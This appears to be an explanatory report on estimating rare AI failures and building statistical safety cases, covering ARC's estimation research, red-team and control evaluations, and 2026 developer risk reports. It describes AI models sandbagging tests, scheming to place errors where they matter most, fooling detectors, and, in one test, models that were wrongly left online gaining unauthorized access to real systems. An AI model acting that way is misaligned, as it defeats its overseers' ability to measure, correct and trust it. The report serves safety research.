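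Every network starts with random weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) therefore wants to start with an estimate that is right for a random network and update it as training changes the weights. If training produced a model that sometimes deliberately causes a catastrophe, the updates should incorporate whatever led to that behavior. In this sense, the estimate would use as much information as training did. *Competing with sampling*, ARC's 2025 account of the program, suggests that the estimate could take about as much computation as training, doubling the total computation.

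### The first test on language models

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) reports ARC's first empirical test. It used three small transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, with one, two and four layers. The inputs were short strings of random tokens from eight sources, including Python code, English words and hexadecimal characters. The rare event, used in place of a catastrophe, was the model ranking a particular token as the most likely to come next.

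For most combinations of model and source of inputs, the tests used 256 target tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. These probabilities were measured by running each model about 4.3 billion times per source. Each estimation method could use only about 65,000 runs, too few for ordinary sampling to produce most of the targets even once.

Two of the methods were forms of importance sampling:

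- Independent-token sampling estimates how much each possible input token raises the target's score, then makes the helpful tokens more common at each position separately.
- Metropolis–Hastings sampling takes a random walk through possible inputs, changing one token at a time and favoring inputs that give the target a high score. It can find tokens that matter only in combination.

The other two used the model's activations and did not search for inputs that produced the target:

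- Quadratic logit decomposition runs the model on ordinary inputs and splits its final internal state on each one into two uncorrelated parts. It then pairs every first part with every second part, which turns 65,000 runs into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, and counts how many would produce the target. This is valid if the two parts are independent.
- Gaussian logit difference fits a normal distribution to the gap between the target's score and the highest score.

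The table shows how far off a typical estimate was, calculated from the average squared errors that Wu and Hilton report on a logarithmic scale. The last row shows the error from using the best single guess for every target from a source, which is roughly what ordinary sampling could achieve.

| Method | One layer | Two layers | Four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent-token sampling | 4.4-fold | 6.0-fold | 7.5-fold |
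| Metropolis–Hastings sampling | 6.1-fold | 5.9-fold | 5.3-fold |
| Quadratic logit decomposition | 7.1-fold | 9.2-fold | 9.3-fold |
| Gaussian logit difference | 11-fold | 12-fold | 12-fold |
| Best single guess | 13-fold | 14-fold | 14-fold |

Importance sampling performed best at every model size. It also performed best on Wu and Hilton's main measure, which penalizes underestimates more heavily than overestimates. For the four-layer model, the average penalty was 1.48 for Metropolis–Hastings importance sampling, 2.16 for quadratic logit decomposition and 2.62 for the single guess.

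Even the best results are less impressive than they look, because Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates before scoring them, partly because many of the raw estimates were zero. The adjustment used a formula fitted to the true probabilities of the other targets. A developer would need to already know the probabilities of similar rare events to make this adjustment.

The comparison was unfair to quadratic logit decomposition in one way, because that method used the same 65,000 runs for all 256 targets, whereas importance sampling needed new runs for each. But when Wu and Hilton gave it many more runs, its accuracy leveled off below importance sampling's. The assumption that the two parts were independent was evidently too inaccurate. The Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* also describes the two versions of importance sampling as relatively simple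 and suggests that more advanced ones might have been more accurate, which would have widened the gap.

ARC still prefers methods that don't search for failures, because some failures are practically impossible to find. For instance, the function SHA-256 scrambles any input into 256 bits. Nobody can feasibly find an input whose output begins with 100 zeros, so importance sampling would give an estimate of zero. But someone who knows that the outputs behave like random bits can estimate the probability of such an output as 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁻³⁰.

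The experiment covered only single tokens, which a developer could block with a filter. It doesn't show that anyone can estimate the probability of harmful behavior in a trained model from the model's internal structure. Hilton said in 2025 that methods which don't analyze internal structure still performed better.

### Competing with random sampling

ARC then turned to simpler networks and a more specific goal, the matching sampling principle, set out in *Competing with sampling*. This is the conjecture that every network has an explanation, about as long as its list of weights, that would let an algorithm estimate the network's average output as well as random sampling could in about the same computing time. For example, the algorithm would match the accuracy of sampling with 1,000 runs of the network in about the time those runs take.

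The explanation is data for the algorithm and needn't make sense to a person. The algorithm must also be "mechanistic", meaning that it derives its estimate from the network's structure without assuming that the inputs it tested are typical of the rest. ARC has no formal definition of this term. Because an explanation could simply contain the answer, the principle requires good estimates on average across many randomly chosen questions about the same network.

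Matching the accuracy of sampling would not be enough for rare events. If a catastrophe has a probability of one in 100 million, an estimate from 1,000 samples typically has an error of about three in a million. That is 300 times the probability, so an algorithm that always output zero would do better. ARC expects that a method that can match sampling on every network would greatly outperform sampling on trained networks, because they have more structure to exploit, but this is a hope and doesn't follow from the principle.

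ARC's first result concerned random half-spaces. Each half-space is one side of a flat surface through the center of a sphere, and the task is to estimate the probability that a random point on the sphere lies in all of several randomly chosen half-spaces. With 20 half-spaces, this probability averages about one in a million, and the algorithm must estimate how the particular arrangement changes it. ARC's algorithm adds one half-space at a time and keeps a polynomial approximation of the region that remains. ARC reports that the algorithm is competitive with sampling in theory and in practice.

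The same approach works for some other random problems, including random logical formulas. *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), gives technical notes on it. In 2025, ARC had no solution for surfaces positioned by a learning algorithm.

### From a proof sketch to a theorem

In 2025, ARC also believed it could match sampling on wide networks with random weights, but had only experiments and a sketch of a proof. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) supplied the proof. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a basic network in which every unit in one layer connects to every unit in the next.

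Their method passes a distribution through the layers, as in ARC's original illustration, but describes it in more detail using statistics called cumulants. First-order cumulants are the activations' averages, and second-order cumulants describe how pairs of activations vary together. Higher-order cumulants describe relationships among three or more activations. Because these higher-order cumulants are all zero for a normal distribution, they measure how far the activations depart from normality. The method tracks more orders when the estimate must be more accurate.

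For a network with *n* units in each layer and a fixed number of layers, sampling takes time proportional to *n*²/*ε*² to bring the average squared error down to about *ε*². The best version of the new method takes time proportional to *n*/*ε*², a factor of *n* faster. The theorem applies only if the target error is small enough for the network's width and each unit applies a polynomial function. The polynomial condition excludes ReLU, although Wu and colleagues expect to be able to remove it. The guarantee is also an average over random weights, so the estimate for a particular network could be much worse.

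In experiments on ReLU networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the method sometimes matched sampling's accuracy with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. It often took longer to run, because ARC had not seriously tried to optimize it for real hardware.

The results for rare events are the most relevant to safety. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that, using about as much arithmetic as *N* samples would take, the method sometimes estimated to within 30% probabilities that were 100 times lower than 1/*N*. If this held for *N* equal to a million, the method could sometimes estimate a probability of one in 100 million with that accuracy. But this is an experimental finding on random networks, and the theorem covers only their average output.

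| Problem | State of the evidence |
|---|---|
| Random half-spaces | ARC reports success in theory and in experiments |
| Average output of wide random networks | Proved for polynomial functions and fixed depth, tested with ReLU |
| Rare outputs of wide random networks | Experiments only |
| Two-layer networks with a trained second layer | Partial progress reported in 2025 |
| Any trained network, given a suitable explanation | Conjecture |

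### How far this is from a deployed model

The method depends on random weights. In a wide random network, the higher-order cumulants are generally small enough to ignore. Training can make a particular cumulant large, and an algorithm that ignored it could miss the relationship that leads to a catastrophe. ARC suspects that the algorithm could use an explanation built up during training to choose which cumulants to track. It compares its work so far to the base case of a proof by induction, with training as the much harder inductive step.

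ARC has come closest to that step with a two-layer network that has a very wide hidden layer and in which only the second layer is trained. In 2025, ARC believed it could learn the necessary explanation alongside training. It still needed an efficient way to add up the many terms the explanation produced, except when the hidden layer was so wide that there was time for brute force.

The network with four hidden layers of 256 units has about 330,000 weights, while the largest model that Schwarzer and Niekum tested has 32 billion. What the networks do differs too, and this matters at least as much as size. The theorem covers one pass through a network with random numbers as input, while an agent makes thousands of passes, reads its own earlier output and runs other programs. When an audience member raised this problem, Hilton agreed that a practical method would have to handle all of it and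 said this "sounds kind of scarily ambitious".

### Choosing the input distribution

Even a perfect version of the method would estimate a probability for an input distribution that somebody chose in advance, which might not include the triggers that matter. Hilton replies that a tester can widen the distribution without knowing the trigger. In his example, a model plans to misbehave once it believes the year is 2032. A tester who writes fake news articles from 2032 will probably get some details wrong, such as the name of the president, and the model will notice. The tester could instead randomize those details, so that a few articles would convince the model by chance.

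Suppose three details each have 1,000 plausible values and only one combination is convincing. Finding it by sampling would take about a billion articles. An estimator that used the model's internal structure might identify three units, each of which responds to the convincing value of one detail, and determine that the model would misbehave if all three were active together. It could then estimate the probability at one in a billion without producing a convincing article.

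This answer works well for triggers that a tester can roughly describe, but less well for triggers the tester can't imagine, because the distribution then has to be far wider. In the earlier example of uniformly random 100-token inputs, a single catastrophic input would have a probability of about 10⁻⁴⁷⁰. To detect it, the estimator would have to distinguish that probability from zero, which is like deciding whether a logical formula has any solution.

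The matching sampling principle wouldn't guarantee this either, because it only concerns average accuracy over random questions. ARC says that accuracy on every question would be "too much to ask for". An attacker who chooses the input effectively chooses the question, and the estimate could be inaccurate for that question.

### When the model can fool the detector

A model that is more capable than the detector might find harmful actions that the detector judges safe. ARC's original plan partly allows for this, because the detector can be useful even if it catches such actions extremely rarely. If it caught a kind of sabotage once in a trillion attempts, ordinary testing would never reveal it, but ARC hopes that a good estimator would find the one-in-a-trillion probability of a catch and that training could then reduce that probability. The plan fails if the detector has no chance of catching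 the action.

For that case, ARC proposes mechanistic anomaly detection. The developer would obtain an explanation of why the detector normally outputs 0, which should be that the model's actions are harmless. A second program would flag any input on which the detector outputs 0 for a different reason, such as the model having designed its action to look safe. ARC would train the model to avoid triggering either the detector or the second program. But this requires a detailed explanation of a trained model, which ARC's estimation research has yet to produce, so answering this objection depends on solving the original problem.

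The estimator also cannot check the explanation it receives. ARC argues that it doesn't need to, because a procedure that builds explanations during training could come with a guarantee of accuracy on average over training runs. A developer would then have to trust that procedure, and would still not know whether the estimate was accurate for the one model they wanted to deploy.

That matters more if the developer also trains the model to lower the estimate. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes this as the plan, and says the estimator must stay accurate under this training (be adversarially robust). Otherwise, training could produce a model whose estimated risk is low because the estimator misses something. The version of ARC's conjecture that covers training is meant to hold for any training procedure, but the theorem applies only to untrained networks.

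## How a probability estimate enters a safety case

Whichever method a developer uses to estimate a risk, the result depends on assumptions that could be false, and a safety case has to allow for this. Let *b* be an upper bound on the risk if the assumptions hold, and *d* the probability that at least one of them fails. Then

total risk ≤ (1 − *d*) × *b* + *d* ≤ *b* + *d*.

The formula treats harm as certain whenever an assumption fails.

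Suppose that tests bound the risk over a whole deployment at one in 10,000, and that the developer has 5% doubt about the assumptions. The total risk bound is then about 5.01%, so the safety case supports a claim of only about 5%, roughly 500 times the bound from the tests. If extra testing lowered the test bound to one in 10 million, the total would still be 5.00%. Halving the doubt would almost halve the total.

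Doubt about the assumptions doesn't grow with the number of uses, because every use depends on the same ones. It stays at 5% whether there are a thousand uses or a million. The bound for the whole deployment does grow with the number of uses, so a developer who has a per-use bound must convert it to a deployment-wide one before adding the doubt.

If a failed assumption would lead to harm only with probability *h*, the doubt adds *d* × *h* to the total, and an *h* of 10% would bring the total in the example down to about 0.5%. But the evidence for *h* can't depend on the same assumption. For instance, a developer who doubts the red team's skill can't use the red team's results to argue that harm would be unlikely anyway.

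Sampling error is less of a problem than doubt about assumptions. After 300 independent trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 1%. Someone who initially considered all failure rates equally plausible would put the chance of failure on the next trial at about 0.3%, because a true rate above 1% would probably be only slightly above it. If the red team was too weak, the trials put no similar limit on how far the true rate could be from the estimate.

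### Where the doubt comes from

An estimate from a control evaluation depends on at least four assumptions: the red team is at least as capable as the model, the test resembles deployment, evaluators recognize harm when it happens, and the deployed model is the one they tested. If the developer has 2% doubt about each, the chance that at least one is false is at most 8%, whether or not the assumptions fail independently. For this bound to be below 1%, the developer's average doubt per assumption would have to be below 0.25%.

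A test may not resemble deployment if the model recognizes that it is being tested, or if deployment is on a much larger scale. Balesni and colleagues note that some dangerous capabilities might appear only when a system interacts with millions of people and other AI systems. They suggest using more varied tasks and more of them, involving more people in writing them, and letting outside experts scrutinize the results. They still consider some mismatch between tests and deployment unavoidable, and expect it to grow as AI systems take on more complex tasks.

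Developers can test whether graders recognize harm by planting episodes known to be harmful. If graders miss 40% of harmful episodes, 300 episodes with no recorded failure bound the rate of harm at about 1.7% instead of 1%. Even if graders catch all 50 planted episodes, the rule of three only bounds their miss rate at 6%. Planted harm may also be easier to recognize than harm a capable model would cause.

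Automated graders can be unreliable in other ways. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research* describes Anthropic's October 2026 filing with the US securities regulator, made before a planned sale of shares. In it, Anthropic warns that AI systems used to assess other models have shown misaligned behavior, so evaluations could be too favorable. Companies have legal reasons to list risks broadly in such filings, so the warning is evidence that the problem exists but not of how common it is.

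Developers can support the claim that the deployed system is the one they tested by keeping records of every change and having outsiders audit their security. Balesni and colleagues ask developers to protect a model's weights from tampering and theft. If a developer trains the model further, the old estimate may no longer apply, and it is even less likely to apply to a successor model. The Next Web reported in September 2026 that, in tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra showed one unrequested behavior in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

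### Is the red team good enough?

A red team's results bound the model's success rate only if the model would do no better than the red team. Balesni and colleagues therefore require a red team that is more capable than the model. They also require the incentives of both teams to match the purpose of the test. For example, a red team whose employer hopes to deploy the model soon might stop looking too early.

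Developers can give the red team advantages that a deployed model lacks, so the team doesn't have to be more skilled than the model in every respect. The team can study the safeguards in detail and keep trying new strategies after one fails. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a red team tries 3,000 independent ideas and none works. By the rule of three, at most about one in 1,000 of its ideas would work. If the model's ideas were ten times as likely to work, its first attempt would succeed at most about 1% of the time.

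The conclusion depends on the factor of ten, which is very hard to justify for a highly capable model. Such a model might be able to work out privately which strategies would succeed, and so gain the benefit of many attempts without risking detection.

Developers can try to avoid the comparison by having the model itself play the red team, but they then need to know that it is trying its hardest. Balesni and colleagues discuss the possibility that a model deliberately underperforms in tests, which researchers call sandbagging. The main remedy they describe is training the model on examples of excellent performance on very similar tasks, which would make it hard for the model to fake inability.

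This remedy has three conditions. The model must be unable to resist the training. The examples must come from someone or something at least as capable as the model really is, and they must show methods that suit the model. If a model solved physics problems best by simulation but the examples showed only algebra, the training could make it perform worse.

The condition about the source of the examples may be impossible to meet for a very capable system. If a model is better than any person or trusted model at defeating safeguards, no other source can supply examples at its level, and examples from the model itself might be sandbagged. The red team would then be testing a weaker opponent than the real one, and developers could not directly measure the difference.

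Trends across models can provide some indirect evidence. Balesni and colleagues suggest testing models at regular intervals of general capability and checking whether a more capable model does unexpectedly badly on a test of dangerous abilities. Such a result could expose a model that suddenly begins to sandbag. This method assumes that dangerous abilities grow predictably and that the models are otherwise comparable.

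### Clymer's doubts about a mechanical bound

The 2025 control sketch relies on conservative extrapolation to turn the red team's results into an upper bound. Joshua Clymer, a co-author, became more skeptical of this method while working on the sketch. In Redwood Research's *Takeaways from sketching a control safety case*, he recalls imagining a control evaluation as a box that would take in a red team, a set of safeguards and some computing power and produce a reliable bound on risk.

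Clymer no longer believes this, because evaluators have to make assumptions at every step. They must decide how far the red team may modify the model, which harmless outcomes should stand in for real harm, and how to convert the results into a level of risk. The test tasks might even be useless, because a real model could pursue a strategy over a longer period than anyone can simulate. He doesn't think developers can settle all these concerns by experiment, so he expects safety cases to include a fair number of judgment calls.

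The disagreement is smaller than it looks because the sketch's extrapolation method makes *b* conservative, whereas Clymer's doubts are about *d*. A cautious developer might multiply a bound of 10⁻⁴ by ten, but that would not reduce a 5% chance that the red team was too weak. Clymer expects these doubts to grow as models improve. He thinks control arguments looked robust in 2025 mostly because models were still poor programmers, and that he would be very uncertain about safeguards against models that matched the best human experts and worked much faster.

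He is persuasive on this point, because the assumptions he doubts most are also the hardest to test. But doubt about the red team weakens only the reassuring results of a control evaluation. If a red team defeats the safeguards in 20% of its attempts, the real model may be more capable and could defeat them more often. A developer can therefore act on a bad result without first resolving those doubts.

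Clymer also found that the exercise helped him see which safeguards matter most, such as limits on communication between agents. He recommends that at least one person at every leading AI company work through the details of safety cases or collaborate closely with someone who does.

### Stating confidence in the case

In an earlier set of safety case sketches, Anthropic researchers say that a safety case should ideally bound the probability of catastrophe, although they think a mathematical guarantee of real-world safety is probably infeasible. Such a bound has to combine test results with an assessor's confidence in the argument. Conservative Bayesian methods, such as those Strigini, Povyakalo and Salako developed for software, show when testing can reduce the assessor's doubt.

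Suppose an assessor is 95% confident that a system fails on at most one use in 10,000. Before any testing, the remaining 5% of the assessor's probability could all be on the system always failing. The worst-case chance of failure on the next use is therefore about 5%, which matches the formula for *b* and *d*.

1,000 independent trials without a failure rule out a system that always fails. The worst case is now a 5% prior chance that the system fails about once in 900 uses. The chance of failure on the next use is therefore at most about 1.2 in 10,000, so the trials have removed nearly all the effect of the doubt.

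The trials reduce the assessor's doubt here because that doubt is about the failure rate they measure. If the assessor instead assigned a 5% probability to the model scheming and behaving well in every test, the trials would not lower it.

#### Combining arguments

Developers can also reduce doubt by using several arguments. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) suggests that independent arguments might together make a decent safety case even if each has flaws. For example, if two independent arguments are each enough to show that a system is safe, and each has a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that both are wrong is 0.25%.

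A shared weakness can remove most of the benefit of combining two safety arguments. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the model recognizes every test, which would invalidate both arguments. If each argument has a 5% chance of being wrong overall, and their other flaws are independent, the chance that both are wrong is about 1.2%, compared with 0.25% if the arguments were fully independent. The shared weakness accounts for 1 percentage point of that 1.2%.

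#### Checking the doubt

The 5% is itself a judgment, which an assessor could check against how often the assumptions behind similar cases have failed. By the rule of three, the assessor would need about 300 comparable cases without a failed assumption to support a doubt of 1%. Developers have only recently begun to write safety cases for AI, so they have no such record. Estimating the chance that an argument is wrong is therefore hard for the same reason as estimating the chance of a rare failure, and there are far fewer trials to draw on.

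The available history doesn't support very low values of *d*. According to IBTimes UK, Anthropic's filing describes cybersecurity tests in which models were told they had no internet access, but an outside partner's configuration error had left them connected to the open internet. Four models gained unauthorized access to real systems. Anthropic found no evidence that they had pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks, so the incident is poor evidence of scheming. But it shows that a basic assumption about a test environment can be false without the testers knowing.

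### Settings that tolerate some errors

The more harm one failure can do, the more evidence a developer needs. If a setting can tolerate errors in 1% of a model's answers, about 300 clean checks would support the case, compared with 300 million when one error in a million uses could be catastrophic.

Buhl and colleagues describe a setting of the tolerant kind, in which a hypothetical AI company uses an agent for research on AI. The company trains the agent through debate, a method in which a second AI system points out flaws in the agent's answers and the training rewards whichever side a human judge favors. The safety case makes four claims:

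1. The training has brought both sides close to their best possible play.
2. An agent that plays this way makes mistakes in no more than a small share of cases.
3. Continued training during deployment keeps the error rate below a limit, *ε*.
4. The agent can't cause an unacceptable outcome at that error rate.

The fourth claim requires a low-stakes setting, where a few bad decisions can do only limited damage. Let *ρ* be the most that one decision can cost and *k* the delay before retraining can correct the model. If the training objective is perfect, the total loss over *T* decisions, compared with an aligned system, grows no faster than in proportion to

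*ρk*√*T*.

A deployment 100 times as long therefore has a limit on total loss only ten times as high, so the limit on average loss per decision is a tenth as high. This helps only if the company survives its early mistakes. When one decision can cause a catastrophe, *ρ* is as large as the catastrophe, and retraining afterward is too late to prevent it.

An error rate also does not show which answers are wrong. An agent that gave 10,000 answers with a 1% error rate would give 100 wrong ones. Errors scattered at random might do little damage, but a scheming model could put all 100 into the research that mattered most to it. Buhl and colleagues try to limit such coordination by having the agent work in an offline data center for a fixed period, such as 12 hours. The agent then sends back something like a research paper, and the developers reset the data center.

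AI research may not be a low-stakes setting. Balesni and colleagues include subtly flawed safety research among the ways a scheming model could cause an unacceptable outcome. If a company used the agent's findings to decide whether its next model was safe, one wrong answer could lead to a much larger failure elsewhere. The setting would then be low-stakes only if people independently checked the important findings.

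Buhl and colleagues don't think anyone can yet make a strong case of this kind. In particular, developers would need evidence that the model isn't avoiding successful strategies during training to keep them from being reinforced, and there is no robust method for getting that evidence. Even so, limiting the stakes, unlike more testing, reduces the damage if the other assumptions turn out to be false, provided the limit itself holds.

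### What developers published in 2026

In a foreword to Bengio and colleagues' February 2026 report, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, says the world's frameworks for managing AI risk are immature and have few quantitative benchmarks. Later that year, OpenAI and Anthropic published much more detailed accounts of how they assess risk, but these still relied heavily on judgment.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful behavior. The guidelines cover only this kind of training and not deployment, as The Indian Express notes, so they don't address how to extrapolate from a test to millions of uses.

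The guidelines list practices to follow and don't set a maximum probability of harm, according to summaries by The Indian Express and by thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. The practices include stress tests, dissenting reviews in which reviewers imagine how a run might go wrong, and approval by senior leaders. OpenAI also recommends tracking whether models recognize tests and setting thresholds that would block further work. Such a threshold would limit a rate that developers can measure, but they would still have to judge what that rate implies about harm.

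thezvi, a blogger who writes about AI, considers the list good but doubts that following all of it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He also worries about its reliance on enumerating risks. Statistically, this is the problem of coverage again, because a complete assessment of every listed risk leaves out the ones that nobody listed.

The wider process OpenAI described in November requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before public release. At each stage, the company judges whether its combined protections are sufficient for what the model can do and access. An internal advisory group may review the decision, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee it. OpenAI didn't present the decision as a calculation from a stated level of acceptable risk. The process can still stop a release. OpenAI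 held back GPT-6.1 Astra when it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

#### Anthropic's verbal probabilities

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) comes closer to a calculation. Its section on misalignment divides the argument into eight main claims, several of which include a probability stated in words. One claim is that severe and pervasive misalignment that Anthropic hasn't discovered is "very unlikely". Four supporting claims are that it is unlikely or somewhat unlikely, given Anthropic's experience with earlier models and with deliberately adversarial training processes, the way it trained the current models, and its tests of their alignment.

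Combining these four judgments into "very unlikely" requires deciding how far they depend on each other. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the probability starts at 50% and that the four lines of evidence would separately lower it to 20%, 30%, 30% and 20%. If the lines were independent, together they would lower it to about 1%. If all four reflected the same fact, such as the models' good behavior whenever people were watching, it would fall only to 20%. The choice between these assumptions affects the result more than small changes to any of the four numbers.

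The rest of the argument depends heavily on this claim, because Anthropic rates it only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would mitigate catastrophic harm from pervasive misalignment. If "very unlikely" means a 2% chance of such misalignment and "somewhat likely" means a 60% chance that the safeguards would mitigate the harm, the chance that the misalignment exists and the safeguards fail is 0.8%. If the same phrases mean 5% and 55%, it is about 2.3%. Readers who accept both ratings could therefore still disagree about the risk by a factor of almost three.

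The report therefore depends substantially on whether the model would scheme, the term that Balesni and colleagues considered too immature in 2024 to be the core of a safety case. Anthropic has gathered much more evidence about alignment since then, so relying on this term may be more reasonable now. But a scheming model could distort several kinds of that evidence at once. Anthropic lists among the report's limitations that models may recognize tests more often than it believes.

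The report also separates reversible from irreversible threats, a distinction close to the one between low and high stakes. For internal use, Anthropic rates catastrophic harm from both kinds of threat as "likely to be mitigated" when the misalignment is known or appears only in some contexts. That phrase could mean anything from a 70% to a 95% chance. A safeguard that usually works may be adequate for reversible damage, but irreversible damage calls for a much higher probability of mitigation.

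#### Outside reviews

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of Anthropic's report. In a heading, thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* summarizes the review as questioning the methodology but affirming that the risk was low. A reviewer can reasonably reach both conclusions, since it may have reasons other than the report's argument to believe the risk is low.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, call their work relatively lightweight and say they relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions. With this access, reviewers can find gaps in the reasoning but can't check whether the company ran its tests properly. The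 review therefore reduces doubt about the argument's logic more than about its evidence.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi reports that OpenAI signed agreements in November giving closer access to the outside evaluators Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, whose first assessments will complement OpenAI's safety cases. Depending on their needs, the evaluators can see unreleased versions of models, training data and monitoring systems. thezvi welcomes this but argues that it falls short of an earlier promise by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to give evaluators the same access as employees.

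Apollo will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months to assess four claims about subversion, meaning covert attempts by models to work against their developers:

- The training did not give models an incentive for subversion.
- Strong tests and red teaming do not elicit it.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- The reasoning behind it would be detectable.

These claims are mainly about whether models make attempts, which control evaluations don't measure. Apollo has also said it will publish its limitations, including any questions it couldn't assess. OpenAI may redact confidential information, but it may not redact a finding just because it is unfavorable.

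The strength of the other claims depends partly on the claim about detectable reasoning. If reviewers searched a million independent internal uses and found no attempts, the rule of three would give an upper bound of about three in a million on the rate of detectable attempts, but no bound on the rate of attempts that left no readable trace. Balesni and colleagues concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet show that monitoring would reliably catch deliberate underperformance by a model that could scheme without writing down its reasoning.
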